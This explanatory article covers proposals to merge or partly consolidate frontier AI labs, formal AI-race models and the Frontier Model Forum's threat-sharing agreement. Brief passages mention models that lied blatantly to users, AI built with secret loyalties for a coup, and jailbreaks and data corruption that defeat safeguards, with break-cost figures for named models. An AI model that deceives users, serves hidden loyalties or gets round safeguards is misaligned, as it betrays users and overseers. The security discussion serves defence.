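# Partial consolidation of AI development through shared safety research and pooled compute

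## What merging AI labs is meant to achieve, and what lies short of it

A frontier developer is a company or project that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. At the end of 2026 there are only a few, most of them American. 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (August 2026) covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which has merged with the rocket company SpaceX. Meta now belongs on the list too, since its model Muse Wonder ranked fourth in late November on Arena, a website where users compare answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. According to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Google held the first three places that week, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd, a little ahead of models from Alibaba and Zhipu.

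Google's leading model was only 39 points ahead of Kimi K3 in a ranking based on votes. On the usual Elo formula, voters would prefer Google's model in about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. Votes measure taste more than ability, though, and standardised tests show a wider gap between American and Chinese models. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) gives test scores for early November of 60 for Google's best model, 59 for Anthropic's and 46 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

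Building such a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the chips and machine time that developers use to train, run and study AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects that can be counted and withheld. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies the weights has the model. Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which take up 1.56 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive. Developers use structured tests called evaluations to learn what a model can do or how it behaves.

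Each AI company decides for itself how fast to train, how long to test and how well to guard its model weights, and each knows that others are close behind. Some people who worry about catastrophic accidents or misuse therefore want the work merged into one project. This differs from state ownership, which Ackerman (2026) calls for in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, because a government could own five laboratories and leave them competing.

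### Full and partial consolidation

Full consolidation means merging frontier AI development into a single project, the only one allowed to build the most capable models. This exclusivity matters as much as the merger, because a newcomer free to train a frontier model could restart the race. Partial consolidation means combining some functions, such as safety research, testing or compute, while the developers stay separate.

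Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined full consolidation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a 2024 paper from the research organisation Forethought that they updated in March 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do nearly all the economically useful work that people do. They define centralising as either merging all the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. They treat "western" as mostly meaning American, and expect either route to need heavy involvement by the US government.

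Commentators disagree about whether strict regulation counts as centralisation. Aaron Scher argued in a long comment on the essay that rules strict enough to stop a race would count, because one authority would then decide who trains what. Davidson uses the word only for a world in which a single project does pre-training, the large first stage of training. His narrower usage is more helpful, because the power to refuse a training run doesn't give a licensing office ownership of a frontier model.

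### The six benefits

Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work in order to finish before a rival. In formal race models, this incentive follows from assumptions about what the winner gains. A merger should reduce it. If a developer takes three more months to test a model and an equally strong competitor releases first, the developer loses customers and investors, and the public gets a hastily tested model anyway. If the two had merged, they would lose much less by taking the extra three months.

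Merging also reduces the number of projects that could produce a dangerous system. Scher compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their makers intend, and some are misaligned. He uses a 5 percent risk per draw as an example. If the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n projects goes wrong is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 5 percent for one project, about 10 percent for two and about 26 percent for six. The draws may not be independent, though, because developers use similar methods. If those methods share a fatal flaw, all six projects will fail, and merging them beforehand would not have helped. A single project can also draw many times, so Scher wants a controlled process in which nobody draws again before carefully inspecting the last ball. Safety therefore depends on how the project behaves as well as on how many projects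 there are.

If AI labs merged into a single project, safety findings would reach every developer, because the people who discover a technique and those who need it would have the same employer. Today, when a company discovers a reliable way to control its models, that method is also a trade secret. Scher doubts that companies will share such methods with competitors. Most of the safety research he had seen them publish, such as work on interpreting a model's inner workings, had no direct use in products.

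Merging could also free up people and compute for safety, because separate developers each write their own tests and build their own secure systems, while a single project would do this once. Sastry and colleagues suggest that if every additional frontier developer brings large upfront risks, a consolidated effort may be more efficient to make safe and secure than a scattered one. But they add that teams betting on different safety approaches in parallel may innovate faster and then share some of what they find. The managers of a merged project also would not have to spend the savings on safety.

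Stronger security mainly means making model weights harder to steal. A single project has fewer systems to defend and a bigger budget for defending them. Scher illustrates this with numbers he says are made up. In his example, a thief has a 50 percent chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three separate projects, the thief must divide the effort, so the chance falls to 33 percent for each, but the chance that at least one theft succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70 percent. Three projects would match the single project's security only if each could hold the thief's chance to about 21 percent.

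The last benefit is the ability to slow down together. A developer that stops alone may let the others take the lead, whereas a single project can slow down with one decision. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative case for a project under several governments, gives this as a chief reason for wanting a monopoly, even a short one. A monopoly would have room to slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, when pauses of even a few months might be very valuable.

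### How sure are the gains?

Davidson and Hadshar accept that one American project would reduce racing between American developers, but they are not convinced it would reduce it by much, because teams inside a project can race each other and a government can restrain several companies without merging them. They also see benefits in competition, since rivals scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety work to look responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. Scher replied that he had seen no such race to the top over the preceding year. Later in the thread he reported a further small-to-medium shift towards pessimism, after several companies released models that lied blatantly and customers used them anyway. Davidson agreed, though he didn't expect a government-led project to do much better by default.

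An American merger would leave out Chinese developers, so the size of the American lead over them matters. The longer it is, the more time the United States can devote to safety. Pooling American compute might lengthen the lead, but it might also prompt China to merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently, or to obstruct the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a loss of competing ideas could slow the merged project down. If politicians had founded it to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to pause at the crucial moment. Davidson and Hadshar can't say whether racing between the two countries would rise or fall on balance, but their best guess is that it would intensify.

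One commenter argued that if the bureaucracy created by a merger greatly slows AI progress, that is the best argument for merging, because researchers gain time to solve alignment. The authors' side replied that this position is reasonable, but that a general loss of competence is a poor way to gain time when somebody has to set priorities well during the dangerous period.

Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would be harder to steal from, but thieves would also have more reason to try and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. A single project could also have more people who might leak or be bribed, since a national crash programme might hire 1,000 people, while three laboratories with 100 employees each have 300. A critic objected that separate projects are only as secure as the weakest among them. The reply was that each project has to meet a threshold of good-enough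 security, whatever a merged one might achieve. On a five-level scale whose upper levels concern attacks by states, the US government could probably bring between two and five projects up to the fourth level, and maybe the fifth. This is a guess from people who say they aren't security experts, but if it is right, a good part of the security benefit doesn't require a merger.

The sharpest exchange was over the urn argument. More projects also mean more attempts to solve alignment, and Davidson thinks that one responsible developer could change the situation for everybody. It could share a working alignment method, produce strong experimental evidence that ordinary training leads to power-seeking systems, or show that careful development can be profitable. He would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.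 Scher was less hopeful. He estimated that these three things, if they happened, would have about a 75, 30 and 20 percent chance, respectively, of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk.

Scher and Davidson disagree mainly about whether attack is easier than defence. Scher believes that destroying is easier than protecting, so an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one adds little safety. In that case the worst project determines the outcome, and fewer projects are better. If aligned systems can contain a misaligned one, the best project may determine the outcome instead. Davidson expects the good example to win by a wide margin at the capability levels of the time and for a few years after, but he allows that this could easily reverse once AI can design weapons able to end the world. So even on his view, the case for merging gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

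### Concentrated power

The main drawback of merging is that it concentrates power. A single project would command more resources than any one developer does now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing in it. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. It would probably also grow closer to the government, because the president's attention would no longer be split among several companies. The worst case that Davidson and Hadshar discuss is a coup in which a small group builds secret loyalties into the AI, or hidden biases towards the group's interests, and no rival developer is in a position to notice.

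Good design could soften some of this. Many companies could be allowed to adapt the project's models and compete in selling them, and the law could bar the project from lobbying or investing in the media. But these safeguards would depend on policy, which can change. Competition forces companies to keep selling to stay in business, and a monopoly without that pressure sells widely only as long as someone makes it. Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that looked nearly robust enough.

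For this reason they tentatively judge centralising to be bad on balance, but they stress that the overall effect is very unclear. They warn those who favour it, "If you are very confident that centralizing would be good — you shouldn't be." They say they would be wrong if only a single project can be made secure enough, if regulation fails to restrain several projects, if China does not speed up in response, or if somebody designs effective checks. Their judgement also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent could accept all their reasoning about power and still want the merger.

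People who favour a single project acknowledge that it could concentrate power. Forethought's 2026 note lists this among its main concerns and proposes dividing control among a coalition of democratic countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which considers what would be desirable if the first AGI project might become a world government, adds a time limit on the arrangement and large benefits for the countries left out. Sastry and colleagues describe the worst case of a joint international project as an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolising the technology.

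Some advocates argue that a single project is coming anyway and that it's better to shape it early, but Davidson and Hadshar disagree. They argue that although rising training costs push towards fewer projects, two can split the revenue and both survive as long as AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. In the later exchange, Davidson said he still thought two projects were probably better than one, and probably better than six. If he is right, the useful question is how closely separate developers can cooperate without merging.

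### Arrangements short of a merger

Partial consolidation aims at some of the six benefits while several developers keep their own frontier models. The arrangements run from exchanging warnings to sharing one site:

1. Rival developers tell one another about threats and weaknesses they have found, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.
2. Developers work to common safety standards, the business of a planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.
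3. Companies open their models to rivals and outside evaluators, who run tests of their own.
4. Government AI institutes in different countries work together on testing through an international network.
5. Several funders pay jointly for safety research that more than one developer can use.
6. Public bodies give safety researchers computing power that they could not otherwise afford.
7. Developers open all their research to rivals and let auditors check what they use their compute for.
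8. Researchers from separate developers work at one high-security facility, which, unlike the exclusive laboratory that some plans propose, leaves their employers free to go on building frontier models.

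## What a model of an AI race predicts when rivals share but stay separate

Much of the case for merging rests on race pressure, which economists and political scientists have modeled formally. A merger changes several things at once: the number of developers, how much they know about each other, how much each minds losing, and how much they must slow down to make a system safe. A model can change these one at a time, so it is useful for judging partial consolidation, which can alter all of them except the number of developers.

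### A race between separate teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level between 0 and m, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's AI is used, so the losers' precautions do nothing to prevent a disaster.

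A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much it dislikes a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose all the teams know each other's skill, and the best team leads the second by d. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety more than d below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning this way is worth at most s − d to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore gains by lowering its safety enough to win whenever e × s is greater than d. The highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up this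 incentive is d/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. With an enmity of 0.5, it runs a 60 percent risk.

When n teams have skills spread evenly between 0 and m, the average gap between the best two is m/(n + 1). If enmity is at least m, the expected risk of disaster is

1 − m/(e(n + 1)).

With m and e both equal to 1, this gives a risk of 0.83 for five teams and 0.67 for two, so merging five teams into two would remove a fifth of the risk. Only one AI ever matters in this model, and extra teams add danger by shrinking the leader's margin, whereas in the urn argument every extra project is another chance of failure. The risks are this high because m is set to 1, which lets a team that abandons all precautions make up for the largest possible gap in skill, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts.

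The formula would give 0.5 for a single team, but it doesn't apply without a runner-up. A lone team gains nothing by cutting corners, so it chooses total safety and the risk falls to zero. This result is an artefact of the model, which assumes that any team can achieve total safety by going slowly enough. A real merged project could still make mistakes, fail to solve alignment, or have impatient managers. The model can compare five developers with two, but it can't measure the benefit of a full merger because it assumes that a merger removes all the risk.

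*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of firms from a different starting point. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry-wide pool is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, making the resulting AGI more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also disputes the common intuition that the prospect of a large enough shared disaster would deter early deployment.

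### What rivals know about each other

Developers who share research or test each other's models also learn how advanced their rivals are. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that this knowledge can raise the risk. They compare the public case above with two others. If no team knows even its own skill, every team chooses a safety level of m/(en). If each team knows only its own skill x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). In both cases, the safety level is capped at 1.

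When m and e are both 1, private and public knowledge carry the same risk, and total ignorance is a little safer: 0.80 for five teams and 0.50 for two. The difference between private and public knowledge appears when skill counts for more. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the paper's formulas give these risks:

| Highest possible skill (m) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
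| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

With private knowledge, only teams that know they are weak take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. The chance that every team is weak falls in proportion to 1/mⁿ as m rises. With public knowledge, even a very skilled leader takes risks if a rival is close behind, and the chance of a close rival falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/m. Teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, have less reason to take risks because they can't tell whether they are weak or a rival is close.

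Enmity also affects whether openness is better. For five teams with m at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 67 percent with public knowledge and 72 percent with private knowledge, so openness is slightly better here.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a lead improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. In their main illustration, where enmity is 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state whose performance is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because cutting corners adds less to a state's chance of winning and rivals who discover they are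 far apart compete less.

Their historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their arsenal without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. The United States hurried to build missiles, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But openness also started a race when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957 and the Americans, who were close behind, rushed to launch their own satellite.

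In these models, each side chooses its safety level once. If rivals can observe and respond to each other, information can also help them hold back by exposing cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Each can hold back on the understanding that both will race if either cheats. But if a firm can hide its internal AI systems for a while before deploying them, it can build a lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, holding back then works only if this delay in deployment is short enough.

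Faster detection doesn't always help. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, considers firms that stop development for good. It finds that racing for ever can become self-enforcing if news of a rival's stop travels too slowly. But when firms only half trust each other, somewhat faster news can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

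Knowing how skilled a close rival is can make a decisive race more dangerous, while knowing that the rival is keeping to an agreed pace makes restraint easier. Sharing arrangements therefore have to distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge, even though the same test result can reveal both.

### Trust and cheaper safety

Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, but they also suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, and agreeing on common aims. Under their formulas, if five teams with public knowledge and m at 1 halve their enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk falls from 0.83 to 0.67. Merging the five teams into two while leaving enmity at 1 would have the same effect.

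Shared safety findings could also help by reducing how much precautions slow a team down. The 2013 paper doesn't model this, but it is easy to add. If a shared technique halves that slowdown, a team's score becomes its skill minus half its safety, and a lead of any given size allows twice as much safety. This is equivalent to doubling m, so for five teams the risk again falls from 0.83 to 0.67.

On this model, developers could get a good part of a merger's benefit without merging. But halving enmity would be much harder in a real industry than in the model. A company that owned part of a rival would mind the rival's success less, whereas a joint workshop on evaluations might not change who gains from winning. The model also takes the cost of safety as given. If a developer withheld its best technique for commercial reasons, that cost would stay the same for the others.

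### The share captured

To compare arrangements with a merger, it helps to have a single measure. The share captured is the fall in risk that an arrangement brings, divided by the fall that full consolidation would bring:

share captured = (risk now − risk with the arrangement) ÷ (risk now − risk after a merger).

If five developers each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and we assume for now that their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6 percent. Merging them into a single project with the same 5 percent risk would lower this by 17.6 percentage points. If the five instead stay separate but share safety findings, and each cuts its risk to 3 percent, the overall risk falls to 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1 percent. That is a reduction of 8.5 points, about 48 percent of the reduction from merging.

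That calculation slightly overstates how much of the merger's benefit sharing captures, because the merged project would have the same findings. If the merged project's risk also falls to 3 percent, the merger lowers risk by 19.6 points, and sharing captures only 43 percent of that reduction. To match a merged project that stays at 5 percent, the five separate developers would each have to reach about 1 percent.

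An arrangement can work very well for its members and still capture little of the benefit if a few developers stay outside. If only three of the five developers get the findings and the other two each stay at 5 percent risk, the overall risk is 17.6 percent and the share of the benefit captured falls from 48 to 28 percent.

In these figures, every catastrophe counts equally, whichever developer causes it, as in the urn argument. The figures also leave out the race, because they are based on the assumption that developers who receive safety findings otherwise behave as before.

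### When everyone has the same flaw

Real failures may not be independent. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms whose systems may share a flaw. If each system has a probability λ of being unsafe and the correlation between the two failures is ρ, the chance that both are unsafe is λ² + ρλ(1 − λ). When λ is 5 percent, this chance is 0.25 percent if the failures are independent, 2.6 percent if their correlation is 0.5, and 5 percent if they are perfectly correlated.

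The same formula results if the firms share a single fate with probability ρ and otherwise face separate risks. Applying this picture to five developers changes the share captured considerably:

| Correlation (ρ) | Overall risk at 5% each | Overall risk at 3% each | Share captured if the merged project stays at 5% | Share captured if it also reaches 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 22.6% | 14.1% | 48% | 43% |
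| 0.5 | 13.8% | 8.6% | 60% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 4.1% | 150% | 70% |
| 1 | 5.0% | 3.0% | no benefit to share | 100% |

As correlation rises, merging reduces risk less, because five copies of one flawed method are hardly more dangerous than one, but better methods still help everyone. At a correlation of 0.9, sharing findings reduces risk more than a merger that yields no new findings, which is why the share can exceed 100 percent. At a correlation of 1, only a better method can reduce the risk.

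Sharing could, however, make developers' failures more correlated by persuading everyone to adopt the same technique. Whether that is bad depends on whether Scher or Davidson is right about attack and defence. If one misaligned system is enough for a catastrophe, correlation does little harm, because overlapping failures lower the chance of any failure. If good systems can contain a bad one, the danger is that all of them fail. With five independent developers at 5 percent risk each, the chance that all fail is about one in three million. If they share findings that cut each one's risk to 3 percent but raise the correlation from zero to one half, that chance rises to 1.5 percent. Someone who expects good systems to contain bad ones should therefore want developers to share test results and warnings about flaws, but be more wary of a single shared method of alignment.

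Choi and colleagues add that correlation can encourage firms to deploy too early. In their model, the first firm to enter the market keeps more than half of it if its system proves safe. This advantage is worth most when the rival's system is also likely to be safe, since an unsafe rival would have to withdraw and leave the whole market to the safe firm anyway. Correlation makes it more likely that both systems are safe, so it increases the reward for going first. When pre-release testing is imprecise, however, firms may wait, hoping to learn from the rival's experience. Firms in the model can pay for the damage, withdraw an unsafe system and keep operating, so the argument applies more easily to serious accidents than to a catastrophe that nobody survives.

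### When safer technology speeds up the race

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, shows how safety findings can backfire. In its model, two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. Both learn more about it over time, at rates that depend on luck, and each repeatedly decides whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough learns enough to make the technology completely safe.

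Making the powerful version safer reduces the chance that each use ends in disaster, but it also makes states more willing to use it. Economists call this greater willingness risk compensation. One state's decision to take the risk also puts pressure on the other to do the same.

In one example, enmity is low, at 0.3, and one state starts a step behind the other. If the powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything at first, and both use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but both states use the powerful version if it catches up. Below about 17 percent, they use the powerful version at every stage. A safety finding that lowers the risk from 21 percent to just under 17 percent therefore leads two cautious states to use the powerful version throughout, which raises the chance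 that the race ends in disaster. Further improvements reliably make the race safer only once the risk is below about 17 percent.

Lower enmity between rivals never increases the risk in the best available equilibrium, but it makes small safety improvements more likely to backfire. Bitter rivals may already be using their most dangerous technology, so making it safer only reduces the risk. Friendlier rivals may be holding back because the technology is dangerous, and a small improvement could lead them to use it. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety findings until these are good enough to reduce the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead.

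Risk compensation lowers the share of the merger's benefit that sharing captures. In the example of five independent developers, shared findings could bring each one's risk from 5 to 3 percent, but if the developers use half of that gain to move faster, each ends up at 4 percent. The overall risk is then 18.5 percent, and the share captured falls from 48 to 24 percent. If moving faster adds more risk than the shared findings remove, the share is negative. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of a safety gain. If that held here, sharing would capture between 32 and 36 percent of the merger's benefit. These results come from a calibrated scenario, but they suggest that racing can weaken a safety gain without eliminating it.

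*Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more encouraging. Fudenberg and Koh assume that AI is free of catastrophic risk up to a certain level of capability, and that safety research steadily raises this level. Firms that go beyond it risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and the disaster rate is constant above the safe level. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. The firms can sustain a safe pace when the disaster rate is at least 1 − g, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium when it is above 2(1 − g). If the disaster rate is 0.3, the firms race when g is 0.5 (cutoffs of 0.5 and 1), either racing or restraint can last when g is 0.8 (0.2 and 0.4), and only restraint can last when g is 0.9 (0.1 and 0.2).

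Faster safety research helps here because firms that stay within the safe level can still grow quickly, so they give up less by not racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it instead improves the dangerous option and makes it more attractive. Most findings that frontier developers could share today probably resemble the second case, since a better filter or monitoring tool makes a risky model somewhat less risky without establishing a level at which it is safe. Shared standards would be closer to the first case if developers could use them to determine reliably how far they could safely go.

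Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources, such as compute, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on the size of the market. When there are only a few firms, extra resources may let them spend more on safety as well as on speed. Public compute that firms can use for anything could therefore reduce the danger or add to it.

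In the 2013 model, the closest race is the most dangerous, because a narrow lead leaves no room for safety. Stafford and colleagues find that when enmity is high, a close race can be safer than one with a capable but frustrated laggard. In their model, the laggard can win only by taking a risk on technology it barely understands, but if it caught up, it could compete just as well with less risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to this. Its human players chose between safe and unsafe development in a race of uncertain length, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. However, the experiment varied the private risk that players faced, and people playing a short game may behave differently from a company with a board and investors.

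Developers could share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because the laggard stands to lose the leader's help if it breaks its promise. A developer that gives away its safety findings unconditionally has no such leverage over a rival that uses them to go faster.

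## The Frontier Model Forum: rivals exchanging threat information

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which six American companies warn each other about attacks on their AI models and dangerous abilities they find in those models. They still compete in everything else.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. The executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), named the same six members in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a congressional subcommittee that June. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

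On launch day, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby. Its US tax status is 501(c)(6), the category for business leagues. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific measures, though he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law lets companies share.

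The Frontier Model Forum's members fund and oversee it, according to its *Our mission* page, and each has a seat on the board. Four of the six board members listed in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) had jobs in policy or public affairs, and none had a title that suggests running a safety research team. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. The founding statement, *Our purpose*, also promised an advisory board of people from a range of backgrounds, but the current description of the Forum's governance lists only the director and the members' board.

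To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company somewhat behind the leaders can still qualify. Under the 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page, an applicant must also publicly accept that frontier models pose risks, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing them, and support outside research. It must have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, though the company itself decides when to do so. It must also help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

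### The March 2025 agreement

The members shared some warnings before they had a formal agreement. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards, and when OpenAI reported on malicious users. Meanwhile, the companies' experts and lawyers spent about a year deciding what else rivals could safely tell each other. All the members signed the resulting agreement, which the Forum made public on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

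The agreement covers three kinds of information, and each gives away something different about the company that sends it:

| Category | What a member may send | What rivals learn about the sender |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, ways of corrupting training data, other methods of defeating safeguards | Where its defences fail |
| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate models, by what route, and what traces they leave | Who has attacked it |
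| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons or serious cyberattacks, or could act autonomously | How advanced its models are |

Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a jailbreak that makes models help with attacks on power grids. The agreement is voluntary, so Anthropic may share the jailbreak with other members through the Forum or keep it to itself. If Anthropic shares it, Google's engineers can try it on Gemini, build a test from it, or generate artificial training examples that teach Gemini to refuse. They are not allowed to use it to improve Gemini in ways unrelated to safety and security.

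The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for shared information, from detecting attackers to safety research. The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that would reduce the uncertainty about antitrust compliance. The limits on use are probably harder to enforce than confidentiality, because a recipient applies what it learns inside its own laboratories.

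The third category matters most for the race models. Rivals learn far more about who is ahead from news that a model can plan a cyberattack unaided than from news of a jailbreak. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, learning that a rival is close behind can lead a developer to cut precautions. A company might also hold back such news simply because it doesn't want to reveal its progress. Members therefore have the most reason to withhold the information that is most useful for anticipating a catastrophe.

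The agreement does not cover training plans, release dates or the compute that each company uses. It is also poorly suited to sharing alignment methods, because its categories describe dangers rather than remedies. The Forum reports that members have exchanged improved safety protocols, and recipients may use what they receive for safety research. But a company that finds a better way to train honest models can share it under the agreement only if the method fixes a flaw or counters a threat that the agreement covers. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* thought the Forum could fill this gap, because company lawyers and press officers might let rivals see research that they would not want the public to read.

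### What the companies have exchanged

The Frontier Model Forum first reported results from the exchange in its February 2026 *Progress Update*. It said that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from a legitimate biologist or security researcher, or from somebody planning an attack. In May it made the stronger claim that the exchange had led to concrete improvements across its member firms.

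Outsiders have no way to check this. The Forum has not disclosed how many warnings were sent, broken them down by category or sender, or given an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. It is reasonable to keep the attacks themselves secret, since anyone could use a published jailbreak. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings and the typical time recipients took to fix a flaw without revealing any attack method. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether companies use the exchange often or hardly at all.

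Independent tests of the members' models offer an indirect check. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compared the cost of reliably breaking the safeguards of four models. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. xAI is not in the Forum, but Google helped to found it and had been party to the agreement for 16 months. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already used, so improving the weaker models' safeguards did not depend on new inventions.

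The gap had not closed by November. According to the Frontier Hazard Tracker, run by the testing company Gray Swan, a single attempt had a 5.7 percent chance of breaking the chemical weapons safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, against 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Although these tests can't show how Google's models would have done without the exchange, they show that membership doesn't bring every company up to the level of the best. This may be because warnings about attacks are easier to share than defences, or because defences cost money and inconvenience customers.

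Companies also need to agree on which warnings matter. The Frontier Model Forum has a new system for rating jailbreaks, which Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November 2026 in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system, described in the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, scores a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December.

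### Admitting outsiders and reporting to governments

In February 2026 the Forum said it would try out voluntary information exchange with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. Including them would fill the most obvious gap in the arrangement, but each new recipient could also leak a jailbreak. A newcomer would also have to trust a system that its competitors fund and govern.

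The May 2026 brief distinguishes three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting goes one way, from a company to an authority, after an event that meets a set definition, and the law usually requires it. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering, which falls mainly to the company concerned. Two days after the brief appeared, the Frontier Model Forum presented slides with the same title at a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, and said there that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting.

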